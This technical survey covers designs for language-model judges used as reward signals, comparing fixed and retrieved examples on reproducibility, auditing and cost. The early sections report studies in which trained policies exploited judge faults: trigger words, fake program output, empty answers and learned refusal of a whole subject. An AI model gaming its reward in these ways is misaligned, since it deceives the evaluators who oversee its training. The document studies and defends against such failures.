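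A low error rate is little protection if the policy can learn to trigger the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that was perfect except for one planted fault. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% with a faultless checker. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write imitation program output with arbitrary numbers, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Training could collapse even when the checker passed very few wrong answers at the start.

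One of their results favours varied examples, because the policy did not exploit a trigger word that earned the false reward only half the time. If hints earn extra points with some neighbours and lose points with others, the policy should be less likely to learn to hint. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they changed the rubric at each step. A stronger judge not used in training scored an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to science questions. Late in training, the average score was 50.4% with the full rubric and 57.4% with about half the criteria removed at each step. On medical questions, the figures were 28.2% and 30.1%. Each condition had a single run, and removing 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than removing none.

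Retrieving examples by the prompt alone gives only part of this protection. The examples vary between prompts, but each prompt gets the same ones every time. The policy could still learn a shortcut that works with one group of neighbours and use it on every prompt that retrieves them.

Language-model judges can have faults of this kind even when nobody has planted them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. In another study, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge passed. A judge's accuracy gives some indication of whether it will harm the policy. In one comparison, judges with an accuracy of 81% or lower made the policy worse, while those with an accuracy of 92% or higher improved it.

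Plesner and colleagues also replaced their tests with two language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With the larger judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, against 0.900 with the real tests. With the smaller judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each result comes from one run.

Yue and Vance (2026) found that a judge can also teach a policy to avoid a whole subject. In their study, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, which had 814 training runs, they trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Strict judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia.

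The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections, then set the verdicts on these twelve by hand. They tested the trained model on 187 other former-state capitals that it had known before training. It refused to answer 31% of them when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four and 97% when it rejected all twelve. When a grader instead accepted wrong answers with no pattern, the model memorised those answers for the training questions but showed no tendency to repeat the error on new ones.

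The group average could not cancel the judge's error here, even though the judge was equally strict with every answer about a former state, because its rejections lowered the reward for answering but left the reward for "I don't know" at 0.5. The same could happen with advice about secrets if a judge's examples made it too strict about advice but not about refusals.

These results weaken the argument that retrieval errors average out, because one mislabelled case can mislead the judge on every similar prompt. A fixed set can also cause errors on a whole kind of question, but its few examples are easier to check. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the damage in this study, so a developer who trains on retrieved labels should check results for each subject separately.

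### Measuring the shift before training

A developer can estimate the neighbour shift without training anything. The test uses about 200 prompts with two responses each, and neighbours are retrieved separately for each response. The judge scores the second response twice with its own neighbours and once with the first response's neighbours. All three scores are for the same response, so differences between them can't be due to its true quality.

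The difference between the two scores with the same neighbours shows how much the judge varies between runs. Subtracting the mean square of this difference from the mean squared difference between scores with different neighbours estimates 2τ²(1 − ρ), the extra variance that separate neighbours add to a comparison. If the mean squared difference is 0.1 with the same neighbours and 0.6 with different ones, the estimate is 0.5, as in the illustrative rows with unrelated shifts. The developer can avoid most of this extra variance by using the same neighbours for both responses.

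Measuring shifts that depend on the response requires human scores. For each method, the developer can sort responses by a feature that the policy might learn, such as hinting, length or refusal, and calculate how much the judge overrates each kind. A large error in only one subject suggests a problem with the neighbours retrieved for that subject. If the judge overrates hints by about the same amount in every subject, the policy can learn to hint everywhere.

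## Can a judge's label be reproduced and audited later?

A developer can reproduce most labels from either kind of judge, but retrieval requires much better records. With a fixed set, the developer needs to record one prompt, the judge model and its settings. With retrieval, a label also depends on the example pool, the encoder and the search software, any of which may change during a training run. Saving the prompt used for every label avoids most of this difficulty. It also lets an auditor see which examples the judge was given, though not whether they affected the label.

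### What has to stay the same

| To repeat a label, keep the same | Fixed set | Retrieved set |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, label names and output format | Yes | Yes |
| Judge model and version | Yes | Yes |
| Decoding settings, such as temperature and length limit | Yes | Yes |
| Examples and their order | Yes, one list for all cases | Yes, one list per case |
| Example pool | No | Yes |
| Retrieval key, encoder version and numerical precision | No | Yes |
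| Search index, its settings and its random seed | No | Yes |
| Rule for breaking ties | No | Yes |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, it always takes the most probable one.

Reproducibility also depends on the names of the labels. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot on astronomy, repeating the judge's prompt with the original labels gave kappas of 0.90 to 0.95. When the researchers replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions word for word, kappa fell to 0.57 on one set of labels and 0.55 on the other.

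The output format can also affect whether a judge produces a label at all. In an early test for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses had no readable verdict because the model reached its length limit first. Requiring a set format almost eliminated the problem.

A developer who uses a hosted model as a judge may lose access to it if the provider withdraws it. During the same study, the cloud platform withdrew an older Gemini model that the researcher had planned to test. Moving to the next version can change the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of models differently when used as judges. A developer who runs an open model can keep a copy of its weights.

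Ties in similarity can change a judge's label. The pool may hold two records of the same text, with one reviewer's label of "breaches" and another's of "respects". Their vectors are identical, so similarity can't determine which one gets the last place in the prompt. A simple rule, such as choosing the record with the smaller case number, makes the choice repeatable.

### Why the same prompt can give different labels

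Even at temperature 0, the same model doesn't always give the same answer to a saved prompt. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰).

A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies this as the main reason that identical requests get different answers. The company's researchers asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

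When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the model. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang, a program for running language models, has since added a mode that builds on this work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Setting a random seed is no substitute for rewriting the calculations, because a seed controls only the random choice of tokens (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

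Hardware also affects whether a label can be reproduced. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 with 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups when the model calculated in a common 16-bit format. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. Two models that don't write long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points even in 16 bits. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict will probably be harder to reproduce than one that gives only a label.

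Most of the risk falls on borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical differences barely affected token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a judge gives "breaches" a probability of 0.98, rounding won't change the label, but at 0.51 it might.

Across the four judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, two runs of the same comparison at temperature 0 gave different verdicts between 0.13% and 9.7% of the time. A developer should measure this rate before calling a label irreproducible. One repeat per label is enough to estimate the rate over a large sample, but settling a dispute about a single label takes more. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs. When Yagubyan tested closely matched answers at temperature 1, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict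 of 50 runs.

A judge's scores are much easier to reproduce at a low temperature. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), repeated scores for the same response had an average standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. The average scores ranked the 30 responses about equally well at both temperatures.

### Approximate search

Exact search, the method described earlier, compares the new case with every case in the pool. With 5,000 cases and 768 numbers per vector, this takes about 4 million multiplications, which is trivial for a computer. With many millions of cases it becomes slow, so developers use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which checks only part of the pool.

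A popular method is called HNSW, short for hierarchical navigable small world. It links each case to some of its near neighbours and arranges the cases in layers. The bottom layer holds every case, and a random draw decides how many of the higher layers each case also joins, so the top layer has very few. A search then works as follows, in the account given by *LANNS* (2020):

1. Start from a case in the top layer.
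2. Follow links to cases that are closer and closer to the new one, until no link leads closer.
3. Drop to the next layer and continue from the same case.
4. In the bottom layer, collect a list of candidates and return the nearest *k*.

The search can miss a true neighbour if none of the links it follows leads there. In Dana's case, it might miss the pregnancy example and return the illness example instead, so the judge would no longer see a case about a hint. A longer list of candidates makes such misses rarer but takes more time.

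Approximate search is repeatable if the developer keeps the seed, the software and the data the same, even though HNSW assigns layers at random. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) tested HNSW and two other approximate methods. They built each index five times from the same embeddings, with the same random seed, and got identical results every time. Splitting the collection across four machines made no difference.

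The order in which cases enter the index can also affect how many true neighbours a search finds. In *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024), a favourable order raised the share found at a fast search setting by an average of 2.6 points in one HNSW program and 6.2 points in another. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) reports that inserting a text collection in random order instead of file order raised accuracy by 3.7 points at a fast setting and 0.8 points at a thorough one.

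These averages can understate how much the prompts differ. Two indexes that each find 95% of the true neighbours may miss different ones, so they may share as few as 90% of their results. Most judges' example pools are small enough for exact search, which avoids the problem.

Changing the encoder has a much larger effect. Wang, Tallent and colleagues searched 5,000 documents with three encoders, using exact search, and compared the 50 nearest documents for each query. Any two encoders shared only 43% to 54% of these documents. Changing the numerical precision of one encoder moved its vectors by at most 0.006. By the bound given earlier for reworded cases, moving the new case's vector that far could reorder two stored cases only if they were almost equally similar to the new case.

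The encoder can affect accuracy as well as repeatability. When Luo and colleagues tried four encoders in AgentAuditor, their system for judging AI agents, accuracy ranged from 88.1% to 96.3%. With their usual encoder, lengthening the vectors from 512 numbers to 768 lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 93.6%. Retrieval may not explain all of these differences, because the encoder also affected which records entered the pool.

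### A pool that grows during training

Adding examples to the pool changes the judge's standard even if nobody edits the prompt. Wang, Tallent and colleagues added 1,980 documents to a collection of 7,920 and repeated 100 searches. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 documents stayed in the top 50, in the same relative order, and new documents replaced the rest.

Simple arithmetic predicts this result. If *m* new cases join a pool of *n* and resemble the old ones, the expected share of neighbours that stay is

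$$\frac{n}{n+m} = \frac{7920}{9900} = 0.8$$

If a pool grows by a quarter, the original cases make up 80% of it. With five retrieved examples in each prompt, the chance that all five stay the same is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about two-thirds of the prompts would change.

LangSmith, the evaluation tool in LangChain's guide, adds a reviewer's corrections of the judge's scores to the example pool within a minute or two, and later prompts can include them. The default is five examples per prompt. If the pool holds more, the tool picks among them at random instead of by similarity. With 40 corrections there are 658,008 possible sets of five, so the developer can't determine afterwards which examples were used for a label unless the tool recorded them. Developers can view and edit the pool, but an edit, like a correction, changes the standard for later labels.

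A judge that improves every day makes the reward hard to interpret in training, though it may be just what a team wants for evaluating a finished product. Suppose reviewers correct 40 scores upwards because the judge has been too harsh on brief answers. The average reward rises the next day, and the policy seems to have improved although its answers are the same. If the update arrives while the judge is scoring a group of responses to one prompt, it will also score some of them using different examples from the rest.

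A developer can detect a change in the judge by rescoring the same 200 responses after every update. Any change in their average score comes from the judge. If changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change has a standard error of about 0.07.

If the pool is never updated, the developer can't use it to correct new mistakes by the judge. For example, if the policy starts dropping hints halfway through training, adding a few corrections could stop the judge from rewarding those hints. The developer can add corrections at planned points, between groups of responses, and number each version of the pool.

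### Freezing the pool or logging the prompt

A developer can freeze the example pool for a whole run, log the full prompt behind each label, or do both. Freezing the pool helps an auditor repeat the retrieval, and the logged prompt shows which examples the judge saw.

| Question | Frozen pool | Logged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer repeat an old label? | Yes, if the encoder and index also stay the same | Yes, without any retrieval |
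| Did every label in the run come from the same pool? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Can the developer judge a new case by the old standard? | Yes | No |
| Which labels involved a particular example? | Only by repeating every search | A search of the log gives the answer |

Logging prompts takes little storage. A prompt of 3,000 tokens takes up about 12 kilobytes, so a million of them fill about 12 gigabytes before compression. The main difficulty is privacy. If the cases come from real conversations, people may ask the developer to delete them, and any label that relied on a deleted case can no longer be reproduced exactly.

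If the pool is frozen, the log can store case numbers instead of full texts. The table shows a minimal record for Dana's case, with invented values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label number and time | 48213, 6 October, 14:02 |
| Case | The user's prompt and the assistant's response |
| Judge | Model name, and the version reported by the server |
| Settings | Temperature 0, one-word answer |
| Instructions | Version 3 |
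| Pool | Version 12, with 2,000 cases |
| Retrieval | Encoder version, prompt and response as the key, exact search |
| Examples, in order | B (breaches, 0.81), A (respects, 0.88) |
| Nearest case left out | C (0.63) |
| Output | "Breaches", with a probability of 0.55 |
| Fingerprint of the prompt | A short code computed from the full text |

The fingerprint changes if even one character of the prompt does, so a matching fingerprint confirms that a rebuilt prompt is identical to the original. The nearest case left out shows how close the choice of examples was. Here C was well behind, but with a gap of 0.001, a tiny change could have put another case in the prompt. A developer who runs the judge on their own machines should also record the hardware and numerical precision. With a fixed set, the record omits the pool, retrieval and left-out case, and every entry has the same examples.

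Reproducing all the labels still wouldn't reproduce the trained model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites several studies in which small numerical differences during training caused as much variation as changing the random seed.

### What a displayed example proves

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each example can read a fixed set of eight in 40 minutes and will then have seen every example used to produce any label. Reading a retrieval pool of 2,000 cases at the same pace takes 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

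Retrieval has an advantage when someone disputes a label. The log lists the few examples the software retrieved as similar to the disputed case, and a reviewer may immediately spot one that is mislabelled. A fixed set may contain nothing that resembles the disputed case.

However, an example in the prompt may have had no effect on the label. Luo and colleagues replaced AgentAuditor's three best examples with the ones ranked fourth to sixth, and accuracy fell from 96.1% to 91.3%. Because there were only two labels, safe and unsafe, these figures limit how many labels can have changed. If the two accuracies are *a* and *b*, the share *f* of changed labels satisfies

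$$|a - b| \le f \le (1-a) + (1-b)$$

which gives a range of 4.8% to 12.6%. At least 87% of the labels were therefore the same with three entirely different examples. The same calculation for the judge with no examples, which was right 81.2% of the time, shows that at least 77% of its labels matched those of the full system. An auditor who treated each displayed example as the reason for its label would be wrong in most of those cases.

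The judge's explanation doesn't establish whether the pregnancy example affected the label either. A judge may mention the example in its reasoning even if it would have given the same label without it.

### Removing or relabelling an example

A more direct test is to remove the example from the saved prompt and judge the case again. If *y* is the original label, *S* the set of examples and *e* the one in question, its influence is

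$$I(e) = P(y \mid S, x) - P(y \mid S \setminus \{e\}, x)$$

A positive value means the example made the label more likely. The auditor can also leave the example in place and change its label. The following probabilities for Dana's case are invented.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of "breaches" |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy (breaches) and resignation (respects) | 0.55 |
| Resignation only | 0.40 |
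| Pregnancy only | 0.70 |
| Both, with the pregnancy relabelled "respects" | 0.25 |

The pregnancy example has an influence of 0.15, and without it the judge would have answered "respects". The resignation example is the nearest neighbour, but its influence is −0.15, which means it made the judge's actual answer less likely. Relabelling the pregnancy example has a larger effect than removing it, which suggests that the judge uses the label and not just the story. If a relabelled example has a rationale, the auditor needs to rewrite the rationale so that it doesn't contradict the new label.

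Removing one example at a time can miss an influence that several examples share. If two near-duplicates are both labelled "breaches", removing either one may leave the judge's label unchanged even though it depends on the pair. The auditor should then remove all the examples with that label at once. Removal also shortens the prompt and may put a different example last, and these changes can themselves affect the judge. Removing the least similar example from the same prompt gives a rough idea of the size of this side effect.

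After removing a retrieved example from the prompt, an auditor can leave its place empty to test whether the example affected this label. Filling the place with the next neighbour instead tests what would have happened if the example had never been in the pool, which is more useful if the example turns out to be mislabelled.

Some providers don't reveal probabilities. With those providers, the auditor has to run each version several times and count the labels. The test also works for fixed sets, where removing each of the eight examples in turn, over a few hundred cases, shows how much each one affects the judge in general.

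### An audit in numbers

Suppose that a training run produced 100,000 labels, using a pool of 2,000 cases and five retrieved examples per prompt. An audit could have six steps:

1. Draw 400 labels at random from the log.
2. Judge each case again with the same prompt.
3. Judge it with the least similar example removed.
4. Judge it with the nearest example removed.
5. Have a person read the cases whose labels changed in step 4.
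6. Count how often each pool case appears in the whole log, and read the most frequent ones.

Steps 2 to 4 take 1,200 calls to the judge. The results might look like this:

| Prompt | Labels that changed, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 12 (3%) |
| Without the least similar example | 20 (5%) |
| Without the nearest example | 48 (12%) |

Removing the nearest example changed more labels than rerunning the unchanged prompt did, by 9 percentage points. If 44 labels changed only after the removal and 8 only on the rerun, the standard error of this difference is about 1.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Shortening the prompt could account for up to 2 of the 9 points. About 7% of labels, or some 7,000 in the whole run, therefore seem to depend on the nearest example.

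Step 5 shows whether that is good or bad. If the original label was right in 40 of the 48 cases, the nearest examples are mostly helping. If it was right in only 20, the judge may be copying labels from superficially similar cases.

Step 6 makes the pool easier to review. The run has 500,000 places for examples, so the average pool case appears 250 times, but cases whose vectors are close to many others appear much more often. If 40 cases fill a fifth of the places, each appears about 2,500 times on average. A reviewer can read those 40 in less than three and a half hours, which covers 20% of the places.

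For the rest, the reviewer can draw 100 places at random from the log and read the examples in them. Drawing places instead of pool cases gives more weight to the examples that the judge saw most often. If none of the 100 has a wrong label, the reviewer can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the remaining places have one. With a small fixed set, the reviewer can read every example and leave none unchecked.

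### Mislabelled cases in the pool

Luo and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect a judge with retrieved examples. AgentAuditor's pool for this test had only 24 cases, and the researchers deliberately mislabelled some at random. With six wrong labels, accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 96.1% with the correct pool and 81.2% without examples. With eight, the judge was still slightly better than with no examples, and with 12 it was worse.

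Luo and colleagues describe this as excellent robustness, but the figures also support a less favourable reading. Six wrong labels removed 12.8 of the 14.9 points that retrieval had added, or 86% of the gain. The judge saw three examples at a time. If all the pool cases were equally likely to appear, the chance of seeing at least one of the six would be

$$1 - \frac{18 \times 17 \times 16}{24 \times 23 \times 22} \approx 0.60$$

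AgentAuditor's judge model writes each rationale to fit the label it receives, so a wrong label probably came with a persuasive argument for it.

A quarter is a high error rate, and a carefully labelled pool should have a lower one. But the errors in this test were random, and real errors can cluster. For example, one reviewer might mark every hint as "respects". The pool's overall error rate is then a poor guide to how the judge treats hints.

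To find suspicious labels, a developer can have the judge label each pool case using its neighbours from the rest of the pool as examples, then list the cases where the judge confidently disagrees with the recorded label. A person should check the list before changing any labels, because it will also include correctly labelled boundary pairs. This check won't find a mistake that a reviewer made consistently, because the neighbours' labels will contain the same mistake. A second reviewer who labels a sample from each subject is more likely to find it.

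Once someone finds a wrong label, the log shows which rewards it may have affected. If the mislabelled example was used in 2,500 judgments, the developer can correct the label, rerun 100 of those judgments and estimate how many rewards would change. If 12 of them change, about 300 of the 2,500 rewards were wrong because of that label. A wrong label in a fixed set could affect all 100,000 rewards, though a reviewer is much more likely to notice it among eight examples.

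People may also tamper with a pool deliberately. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the share of corrupted cases in the pool rose. A developer should limit who can add or edit cases and keep a record of every change.

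## What does each method cost to run, and what lies between them?

A judge with retrieved examples costs three to four times as much to run as one with a fixed set of the same length, because providers charge much less for text repeated at the start of every prompt. The difference ranges from a few hundred dollars per million labels with a cheap judge to tens of thousands with an expensive one. Several intermediate designs reduce this extra cost, and some also reduce retrieval's effect on rewards.

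### Prompt caching

A language model's calculations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If many prompts open with the same text, the provider can store the results for that text and reuse them, which is called prompt caching. With a fixed set, the instructions and demonstrations come first and the case comes last, so the model has to process only the case afresh. With retrieved examples, the prompts start to differ soon after the instructions. Even if two prompts both contain the pregnancy example, the provider can reuse the results for that example only if all the text before it is also the same.

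According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing a prompt's opening for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price. Reusing it costs a tenth of the normal price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. In October 2025, Anthropic charged a tenth, so the discount has grown on the newest large models.

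### The cost of a million labels

Suppose that each prompt has *I* = 500 tokens of instructions, *E* = 3,000 tokens of examples and *C* = 1,000 tokens of case. If *p* is the price of an input token and *m* the fraction of it that the provider charges for reuse, one label costs

$$\text{fixed: } p\,[m(I+E)+C] \qquad \text{retrieved: } p\,(I+E+C)$$

The table gives the input cost of a million labels at Anthropic's prices.

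| Judge | Price per million input tokens | Price when reused | Fixed set | Retrieved set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $135 | $450 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $2,350 | $9,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $4,700 | $18,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $8,700 | $36,000 |

The last column assumes that 500 tokens of instructions are too few to cache, since providers usually set a minimum length. Caching them would lower those figures by about a tenth. A developer should also check that 3,500 tokens is above the chosen model's minimum. Storing the fixed opening costs almost nothing, about $2.50 a day on Sonnet 5.5 even if it had to be stored again every five minutes.

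If the judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, Sonnet 5.5 costs $3,000 more with either method, so retrieval costs 2.2 times as much as the fixed set instead of 3.8 times. Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that can wait, which helps a team that labels a dataset before training but not one whose judge scores each response while the policy trains.

When a policy produces several responses to each prompt, retrieving examples by the prompt alone keeps most of the caching discount. The responses share the same examples, so the judge can score one response, cache the opening of its input and reuse it for the rest. With eight responses per prompt, a million labels on Sonnet 5.5 cost about $3,400, compared with $9,000 when examples are retrieved separately for each response.

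### Embedding, search and human labels

The search itself takes little money or computing time. At an illustrative price of $0.02 per million tokens, embedding a million cases of 1,000 tokens each costs $20. An ordinary computer can compare them all with a pool of 5,000 stored cases in a few minutes.

Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, so a pool of 2,000 labelled cases costs at least $2,000. That is over six times the $315 difference in cost between the two methods for a million Haiku 5.5 labels. A fixed set contains only a few cases, but a developer still needs a few hundred labelled ones to choose and test it.

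Optimising a fixed set adds little to this cost. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* estimates that GUIDE's search costs $5 to $8 per item with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. An item is a whole grading task, such as one exam question, so the developer pays this only once per task. The estimate covers model calls but not the 163 to 314 human grades for each item. If the search also cost $8 with a Haiku 5.5 judge, the cheaper prompts would save that much after about 25,000 labels.

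### The whole pool in one prompt

A developer with a small pool can skip retrieval and put every labelled case in the cached opening. This costs less than retrieving 3,000 tokens of examples if the pool has fewer than

$$T = \frac{I+E}{m} - I$$

tokens. On Sonnet 5.5, *T* is 69,500, which is enough for 92 examples of 750 tokens. On Fable 5.2, with its larger discount, it is enough for 186, and on Haiku 5.5 for 46.

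Putting the whole pool in the prompt soon becomes expensive as the pool grows. With 200 examples, a million labels on Sonnet 5.5 cost $17,050, nearly twice as much as with retrieval. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that limit. A million labels on Haiku 5.5 cost $1,005 with 120 examples in the prompt and $8,025 with 200. A pool of 2,000 examples would take 1.5 million tokens, which exceeds Sonnet 5.5's context window of one million.

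The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In Bertsch and colleagues' long-prompt experiments, random sets of more than a thousand examples performed nearly as well as retrieved ones. But AgentAuditor's judge did worse with its whole memory in the prompt than with no examples.

This design needs no encoder or index, and the examples don't change from case to case, so one record of the prompt covers every label. Someone still has to label and check the whole pool, and the judge can still copy the label of a stored case in the prompt that closely resembles the case being judged. If the developer adds new cases after the old ones, the stored results for the old ones remain usable.

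### One fixed set for each type of case

A developer can prepare a fixed set of examples for each type of case, such as secrets between friends, medical advice or requests about money, instead of finding neighbours for every case. A classifier then selects the set for each new case. The classifier could be a small language model given a description of each type, or an encoder that finds the type whose average embedding is closest to that of the new case.

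GUIDE's results give this design some support, because its example sets, each optimised for a single grading task, beat retrieval on all three datasets. But GUIDE needed no classifier, since a student's answer always comes with its question, so its results don't show how often a classifier would choose the wrong set or how much harm that would do. If a judge is right 90% of the time with the correct set and 80% with a wrong one, a classifier that is right 95% of the time lowers the judge's accuracy to 89.5%. To improve accuracy overall, the separate sets, when correctly chosen, would have to beat a single general set by more than half a point.

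The examples for each type can be cached, so the judge costs about the same as with a single fixed set. Haiku 5.5 could sort a million cases by type for about $130 if the type descriptions took 300 tokens. For 20 types, GUIDE's search would cost $100 to $160 at the reported price. Labelling would cost more, since at 200 cases per type the developer would need 4,000 labels, twice as many as for the retrieval pool above.

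Per-type sets remove most of the auditing work. With 20 types and four examples for each, a reviewer who spends five minutes per example can read all 80 in under seven hours, and the log has to record only the type and the version of its set. Per-type sets still have some of retrieval's instability, because a rewording that moves a case from one type to another replaces all its examples at once. The classifier should read only the prompt, so that two responses to the same prompt get the same set.

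### A fixed core plus a few neighbours

A prompt can also combine the two methods. The instructions come first, then a fixed core of boundary pairs, then one or two neighbours, then the case to be judged. In the confidences example, the core might contain two versions of the pregnancy story, one in which the assistant hints at happy news and one in which it gives no reason for the absences. The pair shows the judge where the boundary is, and the neighbours show how reviewers treated similar situations.

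Combining the two methods costs less when the core examples come before the neighbours. With two core examples followed by two neighbours of 750 tokens each, a million labels on Sonnet 5.5 cost $5,200, about midway between the two pure methods. Putting the neighbours first raises the cost to $9,000, because the provider can't reuse any of the prompt after the point where it first changes. Putting the core first also leaves the neighbours next to the case, the position that had the most influence on GPT-3.5 in the essay-scoring study.

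Fixing some of the examples should also reduce the shift in scores. Suppose each of four examples contributes independently and equally to the neighbour shift in the earlier model. If two of them are fixed, the standard deviation of the shift falls from 0.5 to 0.35. With noise of 0.4 and separate neighbours for each response, the better response then wins 75% of the time instead of 71%.

The closest evidence comes from Golchin and colleagues, whose mixed prompts did at least as well as the best single method. However, their tasks were not judging, and their fixed sets didn't consist of boundary pairs. This design still needs the encoder, the pool and a log of each prompt, but it removes about half the extra token cost and makes it less likely that every example has the same label.

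### A varying number of neighbours

The number of neighbours can also vary by case, with more for cases like Dana's, where the nearest neighbours conflict. Chandra and colleagues tested this in 2024 on text classification with small models.

1. Label each training case 11 times, with from 0 to 10 of its nearest neighbours in the prompt, and record which numbers give the right answer.
2. Train a small neural network to predict those numbers from the case's embedding and the labels of its ten nearest neighbours.
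3. For a new case, use the number of neighbours in which the network has most confidence.

The table compares this with the best single number of neighbours on a validation set, for Llama 2 13B. F1 is in percent.

| Task | Neighbours, same for all | F1 | Neighbours, varying (average) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the film review positive? | 9 | 88.1 | 4.9 | 90.3 |
| What type of question is it? | 9 | 70.7 | 4.9 | 75.3 |
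| Is the sentence grammatical? | 8 | 64.7 | 2.0 | 67.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 4 | 62.1 | 3.7 | 67.4 |

Across the three models in the study, varying the number of examples raised F1 by an average of 4.1 points. A network given only the embedding did almost as well, and adding the neighbours' labels contributed about 0.5 of those points. The network was mostly learning which kinds of text need more examples, so the results only weakly support a rule based on agreement among neighbours.

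The method doesn't always save tokens either. With Llama 2 7B, the average number of examples on the question task rose from 9 to 9.6. Even if the method halved the examples, a million labels on Sonnet 5.5 would cost $6,000, compared with $2,350 for a cached fixed set. The method also keeps every other drawback of retrieval and adds another source of variation, because two responses to the same prompt may get different numbers of examples. Training takes 11 calls to the judge for each labelled case, and a developer who changes the judge would have to repeat them.

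### Guidance that a judge writes for itself

Two recent designs store lessons instead of raw cases. In *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), the judge works without human labels and keeps a page of general guidance. For each pair of responses, it uses the guidance to write instructions for that pair, chooses a winner and writes feedback on its own decision. After every four pairs, it uses the feedback to revise the guidance.

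Running the full procedure on every pair is expensive, so the researchers also tested a selective version. The judge first compares each pair twice with a plain prompt, swapping the order of the responses. If it chooses the same winner both times, it keeps that verdict. Otherwise, the pair goes through the full procedure, and only these pairs change the guidance.

GPT-4.1 judged 1,247 pairs from VL-RewardBench and 1,000 from Multimodal RewardBench. Each pair has two answers to a question about an image. The table shows how often the judge chose the better answer in both orders of presentation, and how much text it read and wrote relative to the plain prompt.

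| Method | VL-RewardBench (%) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 52.9 | 74.7 | 1.0 |
| Majority vote of five runs | 53.7 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| Retrieved similar cases plus running notes | 62.9 | 76.4 | 12.9 |
| Guidance revised on all pairs | 64.6 | 72.7 | 10.9 |
| Guidance revised on inconsistent pairs only | 64.8 | 80.8 | 3.9 |

The selective version did best on both benchmarks and used less than a third as many characters as the retrieval baseline, Dynamic Cheatsheet. That baseline also rewrites its notes for every case, so the gap is much larger than it would be with plain retrieval. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, so a method that writes a lot will cost more in dollars than these character counts suggest.

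The selection rule misses errors that the judge makes consistently. On VL-RewardBench, the plain judge chose the same winner in both orders for 999 pairs and was wrong on 340 of them, over a quarter of the benchmark. The selective version leaves all of these errors unchanged. With accuracy measured in a single order, revising the guidance on all pairs scored 74.5% on this benchmark, while the selective version scored 67.6%.

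Gains and costs also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the selective version raised accuracy in both orders by 3 to 5 points at 3.2 times the cost of the plain prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised accuracy by 32 and 35 points but cost 15.2 times as much, because more than half the pairs were inconsistent. Qwen3-VL, a large open model, often failed to write usable instructions.

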